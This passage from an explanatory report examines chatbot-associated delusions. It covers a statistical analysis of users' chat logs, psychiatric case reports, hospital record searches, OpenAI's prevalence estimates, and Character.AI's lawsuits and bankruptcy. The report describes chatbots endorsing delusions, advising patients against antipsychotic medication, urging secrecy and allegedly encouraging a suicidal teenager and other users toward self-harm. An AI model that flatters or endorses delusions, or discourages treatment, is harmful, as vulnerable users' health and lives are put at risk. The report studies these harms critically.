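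| Pathway | Half-life in turns | Push after 1 turn | After 2 turns | After 3 turns | After 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Chatbot to user | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| User to self | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to itself | 2.52 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

The chatbot's effect on the user is the larger of the two from the third turn onwards. Both effects are tiny by then, so the difference matters only because delusional messages continued and their effects added up.

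The effects are measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If a conversation has had no delusional messages so far, the log-odds that an average user in the sample writes a delusional message are −2.98, which is a probability of 1 / (1 + e^2.98), or 4.8%. If the chatbot has just endorsed a delusion, the log-odds rise by 0.53 to −2.45, and the probability rises to 7.9%. An average chatbot starts at −2.57, or 7.1%, and its probability rises to about 21% after a delusional message from the user.

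One endorsement from the chatbot therefore has a modest effect on the user. If the chatbot endorses the delusion in every reply, the effects add up to about 0.92, which would raise the user's probability from 4.8% to about 11%. The effects of the user's own repeated statements can add up to about 3.0, so someone who has started to voice the belief is much more likely to continue.

### Why the chatbot's own words mattered most

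The chatbot's influence on itself lasts longest, so it has the most time to accumulate. In an unbroken run of delusional replies, the pushes of 0.95, 0.73, 0.56 and so on add up to about 4.0. That raises an average chatbot's chance of endorsing the delusion from 7% to about 81%, even if the user has stopped endorsing it.

In the actual conversations, a chatbot's own earlier delusional statements added an average of 1.09 to the log-odds that its message would be delusional. The chatbot's influence on the user averaged 0.38, about the same as the user's influence on themselves (0.39), and the user's influence on the chatbot averaged 0.24. For roughly a quarter of the chatbots' messages, the chatbot's influence on itself multiplied the odds of delusion by more than seven. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that a user can set spinning and that then keeps the delusion going.

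This is plausible because a chatbot generates each reply from text that includes its earlier replies, and a reply that fits them is usually the more natural continuation. If it has already called a theory a breakthrough 30 times, those examples probably make it more likely to do so again. Developers also want chatbots to be consistent, which is normally an advantage.

A chatbot's tendency to repeat its own mistakes is a separate problem from sycophancy, and a company could reduce the flattery without fixing it. Most safety tests examine how a chatbot responds to a troubled user, but Mehta and colleagues want them to examine whether it can recover after it has gone wrong. Part of the team has since developed a test of delusion-linked behaviour in chatbots, described in *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026).

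Starting a new conversation might help, since it clears the earlier text, but some users worked hard to keep the chatbot from losing that context. One asked it for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into one conversation after another and kept refining it. A memory feature could carry over some of the same material automatically.

### Prediction and cause

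Mehta and colleagues tested the possibility that these people would have become deluded anyway. In the past, radio and television shaped what people's delusions were about without necessarily causing them. When the researchers removed the pathway from chatbot to user, their statistical model fitted the data significantly worse. This is a test of Granger causality, an economists' term for whether one series of events helps to predict another beyond what the other's own past can predict.

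Adding the chatbot's messages improved the statistical model's predictions only slightly. Across about 181,000 user messages, it raised the probability that the model gave to what each user actually did by an average of less than 1%. With so many messages, even a slight improvement would be statistically significant. Most of the messages were easy to predict because they contained no delusion. Still, the chatbot's words added only a little to what the researchers could predict from the user's own words.

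Messages can also predict later messages without influencing them. Suppose someone discusses recipes in one conversation and a sentient AI in another. Both sides write delusional messages only in the second, so each side's messages would help predict the other's even if neither affected the other. The statistical model lets the starting level vary by person but not by conversation, so a persistent topic could look like influence, especially in the two pathways by which speakers influence themselves. The evidence for the flywheel is therefore weaker than the model's estimates alone would indicate.

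The labels could add to the problem because the language model that assigned them was given the three preceding messages as well as the one it was labeling. An ambiguous remark such as "it's happening again" may have looked more delusional after a delusional reply from the chatbot, which would create a link between the two speakers' labels that their words alone didn't support. When people checked the labels, they agreed with 75% of those marking a chatbot's message as delusional and 67% of those marking a user's. The labels also describe only what people wrote, and someone may write a wild sentence as part of a story or never mention a belief they hold completely.

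Both studies also drew on the same 19 people, all of whom reported harm. Neither study compared them with people who discussed consciousness or physics with a flattering chatbot for months and came to no harm. If the unharmed people's logs contained as much praise, praise alone could not explain the spirals. Most of the messages whose model was identified came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT. The GPT-5 logs also contained flattery and delusions, but there were too few for Moore and colleagues to compare the two models.

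The order of events over weeks is no easier to interpret. In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) note that people often seem to use a chatbot more intensively before their conviction grows, sometimes at night and at the cost of sleep. This pattern would fit a chatbot that strengthens beliefs, but also a delusion that is already developing in someone who turns to the chatbot for reassurance because the world has begun to feel strange. Morrin and colleagues add that nobody knows whether the comfort people get from a chatbot and its role as a source of revelations work together or separately.

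An experiment could settle more of this, but drawing people into months of delusional conversation would be unethical. AI companies hold records that could provide a comparison group. Moore and colleagues ask them to share anonymised data with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which someone's use looked worrying but no harm followed.

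## Patients whose delusions involved a chatbot

The nineteen people's chat logs rarely show how they were sleeping, which drugs they had taken or what a doctor would have diagnosed. Psychiatrists' case reports include some of this information. Someone with psychosis loses touch with reality and can have delusions, hallucinations or disordered thinking. Psychosis sometimes accompanies mania, a period of abnormally high energy, racing thoughts and little sleep. Doctors often treat both with antipsychotic drugs.

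### A teenager who skipped his medication

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who had seen a school counsellor for social anxiety. He became withdrawn and believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed daily paliperidone, an antipsychotic.

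After six weeks he had improved little, and his parents found him increasingly secretive. He had previously spent a few hours on games and social media, but now spent most evenings alone with a chatbot. A peer-support worker who got on well with him learned that he called it Noah and thought of it as "the only person that understands me". When he raised concerns about his medication, the chatbot repeatedly agreed with his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

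With Noah's agreement and his parents', the team switched him to long-acting injections so that he no longer had to decide every day whether to take the drug. They avoided debating whether he was right, but told him they worried that the chatbot's advice had put his health at risk. He agreed to delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory, use it only for short supervised tasks and join a social anxiety group that met in person. Over about three months his delusions weakened, and he began to complain that the chatbot had misled him.

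His delusions began before his long evenings with Noah, so the chatbot probably didn't cause them. But he kept returning to it, grew attached, and skipped doses, which are all three steps of a steering effect. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas consider Noah's encouragement a likely reason the treatment faltered, though they add that the patient may also have lacked insight into his illness. He started the injections and cut down on the chatbot at about the same time, so it is unclear which helped his recovery more. The report quotes no transcript and doesn't mention his sleep or any recreational drug use.

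### Mania after psychedelic drugs

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on a transcript and describes a man in his thirties who had no psychiatric history but had gambling debts and was under stress at work. At a recreational event he took about 10 grams of dried magic mushrooms and a liquid preparation of the same drug, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He had long, emotional conversations with GPT-4o to make sense of the experience, and came to believe that his brain was now perfect and that scientists should study it.

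When he asked ChatGPT whether he had "completed life", it told him he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked whether his insights could make him a billionaire, it said he had "a billion-pound brain". It also gave some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But when he asked what mania was, it treated the question as a sign that he was well, replying that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was "checking in" and wanting care.

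His partner and a friend went with him to an emergency department, where doctors prescribed the antipsychotic olanzapine. ChatGPT discouraged him from taking it, and he refused it, citing that advice. The doctors detained him under mental health law, and he accepted the drug on the ward. His care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". Over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas receded. He later spent six weeks in a private hospital, where he stopped taking olanzapine but still recovered.

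He wrote afterwards that he had begun to feel attached to the chatbot and had ignored his family, friends and doctors. Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of his illness and say that nobody can tell how much the chatbot contributed, if it did at all. The best evidence that it influenced him is that he refused olanzapine, but even that is uncertain because people with mania often refuse treatment without encouragement.

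### A bereaved woman and two episodes

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues describe a case in *You're Not Crazy* (2025) in which the chatbot's role is harder to dismiss. Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional, had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but no history of psychosis or mania. She took an antidepressant and methylphenidate, a stimulant. She had a good understanding of how language models work.

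She began using GPT-4o after 36 hours on call without enough sleep. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wondered whether he had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". She spent another sleepless night pressing ChatGPT to "unlock" information about him. It warned that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed online traces of him and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

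Several hours later a psychiatric hospital admitted her. She was agitated, and believed that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. Doctors stopped the stimulant, reduced the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics. The third, cariprazine, worked. She left the hospital after seven days, no longer delusional.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped cariprazine and restarted the other two drugs. Ms A went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and had long conversations with it about an evolving relationship, "to see if the boy liked me". By then ChatGPT was running GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, she lost more sleep because of air travel, and the delusions about her brother returned. She now also believed that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. Doctors gave her cariprazine again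 and discharged her after three days.

Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs that the chatbot helped the patient's first delusions form, but they concede that the second set arose largely without its encouragement. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* quotes an outside neuropsychiatrist, Amandeep Jutla, who thinks the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

The timing also makes this a poor example of a steering effect. Her first episode followed a night or two of conversation, not weeks of emotional reinforcement. The second came months after she began using the chatbot, but by then it was less compliant.

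### Searching hospital records

Psychiatrists at Aarhus University in Denmark looked for similar patients in the records of a regional psychiatric service. They searched 10.7 million clinical notes written between September 2022 and June 2025, covering 53,974 patients, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings. The terms appeared in the notes of 126 patients. *New research*, the university's announcement of the study, reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed the mental health of 38 of them. Eleven of the 38 had delusions, and others had problems such as suicidal thoughts or eating disorders.

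The 38 patients make up 0.07% of all the patients, or about one in 1,400. This figure could greatly underestimate the harm, because nobody routinely asked patients about chatbots. One of the researchers, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, called the cases the tip of the iceberg, according to Healthcare in Europe. The figure could also overestimate the harm, because a note that a patient became more deluded while using ChatGPT doesn't show that the patient would otherwise have stayed well. The researchers also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to relieve loneliness or learn about their illness.

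*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), a larger American search with similar limits, examined records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee up to April 2026. Of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, 28 (0.013%) had a diagnosed psychotic disorder and chatbot use that appeared to have made it worse. The rate would be higher if only patients with psychosis were counted. The total also looks low given that one psychologist at the same hospital reported seeing seven patients in a year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*).

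### OpenAI's estimates

Hospital records miss people who never see a psychiatrist. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for all ChatGPT users. The last column of the table assumes 800 million weekly users, roughly the number at the time.

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
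| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so the rows overlap. OpenAI calls the figures an initial analysis that may change materially, and warns that its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms. When a condition is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false cases than real ones. Suppose that one user in 10,000, or 80,000 people, shows signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If the software catches 90% of them, it flags 72,000 people correctly. If it also wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else, that adds about 480,000 people. It would then flag 0.07% of users in total, but only 13% of them would show real signs. OpenAI's post doesn't give the actual error rates. The software could also miss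 people who never mention their delusions to ChatGPT.

Even a perfect count of ChatGPT users with psychosis wouldn't show how many of them ChatGPT had made ill, since people developed psychosis long before chatbots existed. If 25 in every 100,000 people had a first episode each year for reasons unrelated to AI, that would include 200,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, and some of them would discuss their delusions with it.

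Bergson and colleagues say that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates. The agreement means little, because they counted patients whose chatbot use seemed to have done harm, over a period of more than three years, whereas OpenAI counted users who showed possible symptoms in one week. The near-exact match between the Danish figure and OpenAI's 0.07% is also a coincidence.

### Did the chatbot cause the delusion or supply its theme?

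Delusions have long incorporated new technology. *AI in Psychotherapy* mentions people who thought that radios were listening to them, satellites were spying on them or implanted chips were tracking them. Some feared such devices without ever using them. Caldwell and Ho (2025) likewise note in *Machine madness* that delusions often reflect themes in the wider society. On this view, someone who once would have believed the television was sending them secret messages now believes ChatGPT is, and would have become ill without the chatbot.

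Others reply that a chatbot, unlike a television, answers the user. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, propose that three features of chatbots combine in an "amplification spiral". A chatbot copies the user's way of speaking, builds new material out of the user's life and ideas, and validates the user's beliefs. Their example of new material comes from press reports about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself. When his mother reacted angrily after he switched off a printer they shared, ChatGPT reportedly went beyond simple agreement and called her reaction "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset".

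This paper was the subject of Harrison Dupré's *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (2026), a widely noticed news report in June. The headline is stronger than the paper, which presents the spiral as a hypothesis and says that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. The paper's main contribution is to separate mechanisms that researchers could test one at a time. A company might, for instance, reduce a chatbot's flattery but leave it just as likely to elaborate on a user's fears.

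If chatbots only supply the themes of delusions, psychosis should not become more common as chatbot use spreads, and episodes should follow familiar triggers such as drugs and lost sleep. If chatbots cause psychosis, some people without those triggers should become ill after heavy use, and the total number of cases should rise. A possibility between these two is that chatbots worsen an illness already under way. The total might then stay the same, but episodes would last longer or respond less well to treatment when a chatbot endorsed the delusion.

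Most of the facts in the three cases suggest that the chatbot was not the original cause. The 19-year-old was already deluded before his evenings with Noah, and the man with mania had taken large amounts of drugs. Ms A relapsed after losing sleep, taking a stimulant and coming off her antipsychotic, and GPT-5 gave her little encouragement. Her lost sleep was not entirely separate from the chatbot, however, since she spent one of her sleepless nights talking to it.

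A Danish case is more consistent with the chatbot having played a causal role. A man in his twenties with no drug use and no personal or family history of mental illness uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he became convinced that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT repeatedly endorsed these beliefs and urged him to keep them from people who didn't understand him. He developed mania, although his smartwatch generally recorded about eight hours of sleep a night. He recovered without taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed.

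His psychiatrists agree with him that it would not have happened without ChatGPT. But he was under a lot of strain, with a thesis to finish, both parents newly diagnosed with serious illnesses and another relative dying. Mania often first appears in early adulthood, sometimes in people with no known history of it. A single case can't show what would have happened to him without the chatbot.

The evidence that chatbots worsen an existing illness is stronger, particularly where they interfere with treatment. Shah and Morrin's transcript contains actual advice against olanzapine, whereas a patient who believes the radio is telling him to refuse his medication is imagining the advice. Message counts from the nineteen people's logs also suggest that chatbots had a small influence on users.

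Bergson and colleagues' records suggest the same. Two of the researchers sorted the 28 patients by the role the chatbot seemed to have played, and a third settled disagreements.

| Chatbot's apparent role | Patients |
|---|---|
| Worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Became the subject of the delusion | 6 |
| Set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| Developed a harmful story with the patient | 0 |
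| None of these | 1 |

Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, a much larger share than among patients who used chatbots harmlessly. Early psychosis may therefore be a time of particular risk. But a first episode doesn't mean someone was previously healthy, and 24 of the 28 had already received outpatient psychiatric treatment. The researchers also found another 28 patients whose delusions featured AI but whose notes recorded no chatbot use. AI seems to have been a theme of their delusions, as radio once was for other patients.

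Of the 28 cases where chatbot use seemed harmful, 24 date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. This fits the idea that a more flattering model did more harm, but ChatGPT also gained many users in that period and psychiatrists became more likely to ask about it.

Many psychiatrists would accept a middle position. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) describes the chatbot as a source of stress that acts on an existing vulnerability, as bereavement or several nights of poor sleep might. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) presents it as equally plausible that illness leads to heavy chatbot use, which then worsens the illness.

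One patient's psychosis does have a clear cause, bromide poisoning. Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, summarise the case of a 60-year-old man who got wrong information from a chatbot, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, and developed paranoia and hallucinations. His case shows that a chatbot's wrong information can lead to psychosis without emotional reinforcement.

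To find out whether chatbots make psychosis more common, researchers would have to compare rates of new cases among similar people who use chatbots heavily, lightly or not at all. A planned study of patient records at South London and Maudsley, a National Health Service trust, will examine how often patients use chatbots and whether that use appears linked to psychotic symptoms. It could improve on the Danish count, but it will still depend on what clinicians happened to write down.

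### Why many clinicians reject "AI psychosis"

"AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis, and the patients who receive the label have different illnesses. Among the 28 at Vanderbilt, seven had schizophrenia, seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features, and eight had psychosis that doctors had not yet classified. The diagnosis affects treatment. If doctors had attributed the drug-taking man's mania to AI, they might have paid too little attention to his use of mushrooms. Patients with bipolar disorder may need treatment long after they stop using the chatbot.

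The term also implies that chatbots cause psychosis, but *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a literature review, notes that the evidence cannot show that they cause it or make it worse. Pierre prefers "AI-associated psychosis", according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Even "psychosis" may be too broad, because reports describe delusions far more often than hallucinations or disordered thinking. Augustin and colleagues therefore use the term "AI-associated delusions". They accept *folie à deux* only as a metaphor, since a chatbot has no beliefs of its own to pass on.

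Olisaeloka and colleagues keep "AI psychosis" as a provisional label because doctors, researchers and the public already use it. But writers use it differently, which makes counts hard to compare. Bergson and colleagues apply it only when chatbot use seems to have worsened a diagnosed psychotic disorder, while other writers include people whom no doctor has examined. Abesadze and colleagues refer to "35 cases", but some of these are opinion articles, one is a survey of 1,004 students, and another is the entire Danish group of 38 patients.

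Research on the subject is also thinner than the press coverage suggests. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 relevant articles, only seven of them specifically about AI psychosis, and describes that literature as heavily conceptual. In October 2026 another news report, Harrison Dupré's *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions of …*, said that chatbots appeared to be causing serious psychological harm. The paper behind it, by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London, draws on existing research. It covers delusions, harmful advice, self-harm and what it calls addiction-like attachment, and acknowledges short-term benefits such as reduced loneliness. The paper is a useful survey of possible harms, but it has no comparison group to show how many of them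 chatbots cause.

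## Character.AI and its teenage users

The patients in the detailed psychiatric reports were adults, the youngest 19. Most of the families who sued Character.AI did so over children, one of whom was nine when she started using the app, according to her parents.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in November 2021 after leaving Google. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that investors valued the company at more than a billion dollars in March 2023, when it had no revenue. Both founders returned to Google in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal.

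### Characters with no task to finish

Anyone could create a character by writing a name, a greeting and a description, then publish it for others to talk to. The description served as the language model's instructions. The characters ranged from video-game heroes to imitations of celebrities such as Elon Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots*. Some posed as therapists or doctors.

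A user who disliked a reply could ask for another version or edit the character's words. The model then based its next reply on the version the user kept. Someone who always kept the most affectionate version would therefore tend to get more affectionate replies, even though nobody had retrained the model.

Unlike a request for a recipe, a role-played romance with a chatbot has no obvious end. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes users talking to characters for weeks or months, with Character.AI storing every exchange. In 2023 the company said its active users spent an average of about two hours a day on the service. A few people who chat for most of the day can raise that average a lot, so it is a poor measure of typical use.

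State attorneys general say Character.AI has more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to people who registered as minors (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). Some children give a false age when they register, which would make the true share higher. Many of the accounts are probably dormant.

### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in federal court that October. Her complaint gives the fullest account of the months before his death, but the case never went to trial, where its claims would have been tested.

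According to the complaint, Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023, shortly after his 14th birthday. Within about two months he had become withdrawn and was spending more time alone in his bedroom. He left his school's junior basketball team and began paying for a monthly subscription. When his parents restricted his devices, he looked for others. A therapist who saw him five times late that year diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, but did not know about the app.

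He talked most to characters from the TV series *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. According to the complaint, this character told him it loved him and engaged in sexual role-play with him. He wrote in his journal that he had fallen in love with it and could not go a day without it, and that they both became depressed when they were apart.

He also told the character about his suicidal thoughts. According to the complaint, the character later raised the subject again, and when he gave a reason for hesitating, it replied that this was no reason not to go through with it. Other messages, which *The New York Times* published, show the character pleading with him not to hurt himself.

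In February 2024 his parents took away his phone after he got into trouble at school. He became despondent, which his mother later saw as a mixture of withdrawal and grief, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. A few days later he found the phone and told the character that he could come home to it right away. It urged him to, and he died moments later.

If the complaint is accurate, the case fits all three links of a steering effect: Sewell kept returning, became strongly attached, and gave up activities he had enjoyed. It is unclear how much the chatbot contributed to his death. His anxiety and mood disorder could have led him to the app, worsened because of it, or both. The character's last message may have continued the love story without the software detecting what he meant by "home", which would make the design dangerous but the message not deliberate encouragement.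 The company told reporters that Sewell had rewritten some of the character's replies to make them more explicit. That claim is relevant to who wrote the sexual passages, but not to whether the relationship strongly influenced him.

### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

In January 2025 Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the First Amendment bars claims for harm caused by speech, including speech that allegedly leads to suicide. Courts had rejected similar claims over song lyrics and a role-playing game. The company also relied on its users' right to receive speech, which doesn't depend on whether a chatbot has rights.

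On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The company had compared its chatbots to other protected media but, in her view, had not explained why words strung together by a language model count as speech.

The judge also allowed product liability claims that concerned defects in the app and not the ideas expressed in it. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app. A character's declaration of love is harder to classify, because it expresses an idea but also results from how the company built and trained the software. The court would have had to decide at trial which mattered more.

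Conway did not rule that the chatbot had harmed Sewell, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. She also left Character.AI free to raise the free-speech defence again. The company never had to, because in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others on undisclosed terms. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also dates the settlements to that year.

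### Other families and the states

Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024. One said that after their 17-year-old son, who is autistic, complained about limits on his screen time, a chatbot told him it understood why some children kill their parents. The other said the app had exposed their nine-year-old daughter to sexual content.

Families of other minors filed three more suits in September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. One concerned Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide in 2023. Like the suits over ChatGPT, these cases cannot show how common such harm is.

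The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued Character.AI and its founders on 8 January, alleging that they marketed a dangerous product as harmless entertainment. An unredacted version of the complaint, made public in October, describes conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users to starve and injure themselves. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that one chatbot called a user a "whale".

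If the quotation is accurate, it shows a kind of harm that comes from a character's cruelty rather than its warmth. A teenager who has become attached to a user-made character may take its insults seriously. Oberoi could not reproduce the alleged behaviour, but the version tested had additional safety measures.

### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

Shortly before Garcia sued, Character.AI began showing a suicide helpline when users wrote certain phrases, a feature that was not yet running when Sewell died. It later introduced a more restrictive model for teenagers and a reminder after an hour of use. On 29 October 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. It limited their daily chat time in the meantime.

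Teenagers could still use the rest of the app. "We are only shutting down open-ended chats", the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said in BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. He hoped teenagers would move to its other features, including a social feed for sharing characters and videos. The company attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators. Futurism's *Scratch That* pointed out that the company's announcement didn't mention the lawsuits.

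The company treated the withdrawal as potentially distressing. It apologised to teenagers in a letter, gave them time to download their chats, and arranged support through the organisations Koko and ThroughLine, according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*. A bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought this might not be enough. KQED reports that she asked the state to warn the public that some young people could be at risk of self-harm or suicide when their access ended.

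Her concern and the case for the ban both depend on the belief that some teenagers had become seriously attached. Ending access abruptly could hurt those teenagers, much as the loss of GPT-4o hurt some adults. If none were seriously attached, the ban was safe, but there was less reason for it.

The evidence of what happened after the ban is mostly anecdotal. Some teenagers publicly mourned their characters, but those who weren't upset and moved on to something else had little reason to post about it. The company hadn't promised to delete minors' accounts, so the 2.1 million that still existed a year later don't show that the ban failed. Some teenagers may have passed as adults or moved to apps with fewer restrictions.

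The ban created a good opportunity for research because people aged 17 years and 11 months lost open-ended chat, while people two months older kept it. The two groups would otherwise have been much alike, so comparing their sleep, loneliness and time with friends over the following weeks could show the ban's effects. The comparison would be valid only if the company's age checks worked, and it would provide little evidence about 13-year-olds.

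### Are teenagers more susceptible?

Teenagers may well be easier to steer than adults, because they tend to be more sensitive to rewards and social approval and their self-control is still developing. Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg (2005) had 306 people play a computer driving game either alone or with peers present. The presence of peers increased risk-taking more among teenagers and young adults than among older adults. This result may not carry over to chatbots, which can't mock or admire someone at school the next day as a peer can.

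Pilyoung Kim and colleagues (2025) showed 284 pairs of adolescents and parents two versions of a chatbot's replies, one warm and personal and the other open about being a machine. The adolescents more often preferred the warm version, while parents were more likely than adolescents to prefer the other. Adolescents who preferred the warm version tended to report more stress and anxiety and poorer relationships with family and friends. This suggests that warmth appeals most to those who need it most. But the participants only read transcripts, so the study doesn't show whether months of such replies would change them.

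Evidence about Character.AI's teenage users comes largely from what they write about themselves. Mohammad Namvarpour and colleagues (2025) analysed 318 Reddit posts by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using the app for creative play or comfort, then found that it interfered with their sleep, schoolwork or friendships. Some had deleted it and come back several times. Repeated failed attempts to stop are closer to addiction than anything the month-long trials measured. But teenagers who use the app without trouble seldom post about quitting, so the sample can't show how common the problem is.

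Claims that teenagers are more susceptible than adults often rest on the fact that more of them confide in chatbots, but higher use does not show greater susceptibility. Suppose 20% of teenagers and 10% of adults confide in a chatbot, and one in 1,000 of those users is harmed in each group. Harm would be twice as common among teenagers, even though they were no more susceptible. To show greater susceptibility, researchers would have to give both groups the same chatbot for the same time and find a larger change in the teenagers.

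The randomised trials of repeated conversation discussed so far recruited adults, so they cannot show whether chatbots affect teenagers more. Kirk's trial found no group of adults that was reliably more sensitive to warm, emotional conversations, but children may still differ from adults. Common Sense Media found that only 5% of children would take a personal problem to a chatbot first, which suggests that strong reliance is unusual. Restricting children's access can still be reasonable while the question is unsettled, because children have less power than adults to judge a product or leave it. This is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that a given chat affects a 15-year-old more than a 25-year-old.

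### Bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind the app, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million.

In a court application the next day, the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). The costs seem to have mattered more, since by the company's own account the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026).

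Figures from the chief executive's declaration, which Bot Mutiny takes from Koebler's outlet, 404 Media, support this. From January to August 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month. Its revenue from all sources had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, which would not have covered its average computing costs, let alone staff and legal costs.

These figures suggest that a companion app doesn't always profit from keeping people talking. Each reply costs money to generate, and a subscriber who chats for five hours a day pays the same monthly fee as one who chats for five minutes. The most profitable subscriber is attached enough to keep paying but doesn't chat much. Advertising and in-app purchases make long sessions more valuable. Character.AI added them in mid-2025 and early 2026, but neither was enough to save it.

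The lawsuits also reportedly affected the form of the sale. *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026) cites a *Wired* report that Disney had asked Character.AI to file for bankruptcy so that Disney could acquire some of its technology without its legal liabilities.

In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), Character.AI told users that the app was still running but would shut down if no suitable buyer came forward. The announcement answered questions about subscriptions and data, and linked to "helpful resources" for anyone who needed support. The link made some allowance for users with long-standing companions, since a shutdown would have ended those relationships.

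### Selling the chat records

The company split its assets into two parts. Disney opened the bidding with $20 million for certain legal claims and a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology. The other part was the app and its users' accounts. The first bidder for that part, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million. It was formed on 13 November, the day before the company selected it. The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure, and Harrison Dupré reports that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

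Two figures for the winning Smirks and Pangs bid for the app appeared after the auction on 1 December. Neither includes Disney's separate $20 million.

| Reported amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Smirks and Pangs' opening cash offer |
| $24.7 million | The cash part of its winning bid |
| Over $32 million | The whole winning bid, including non-cash consideration |
| $20 million | Disney's separate purchase of a licence and certain claims |

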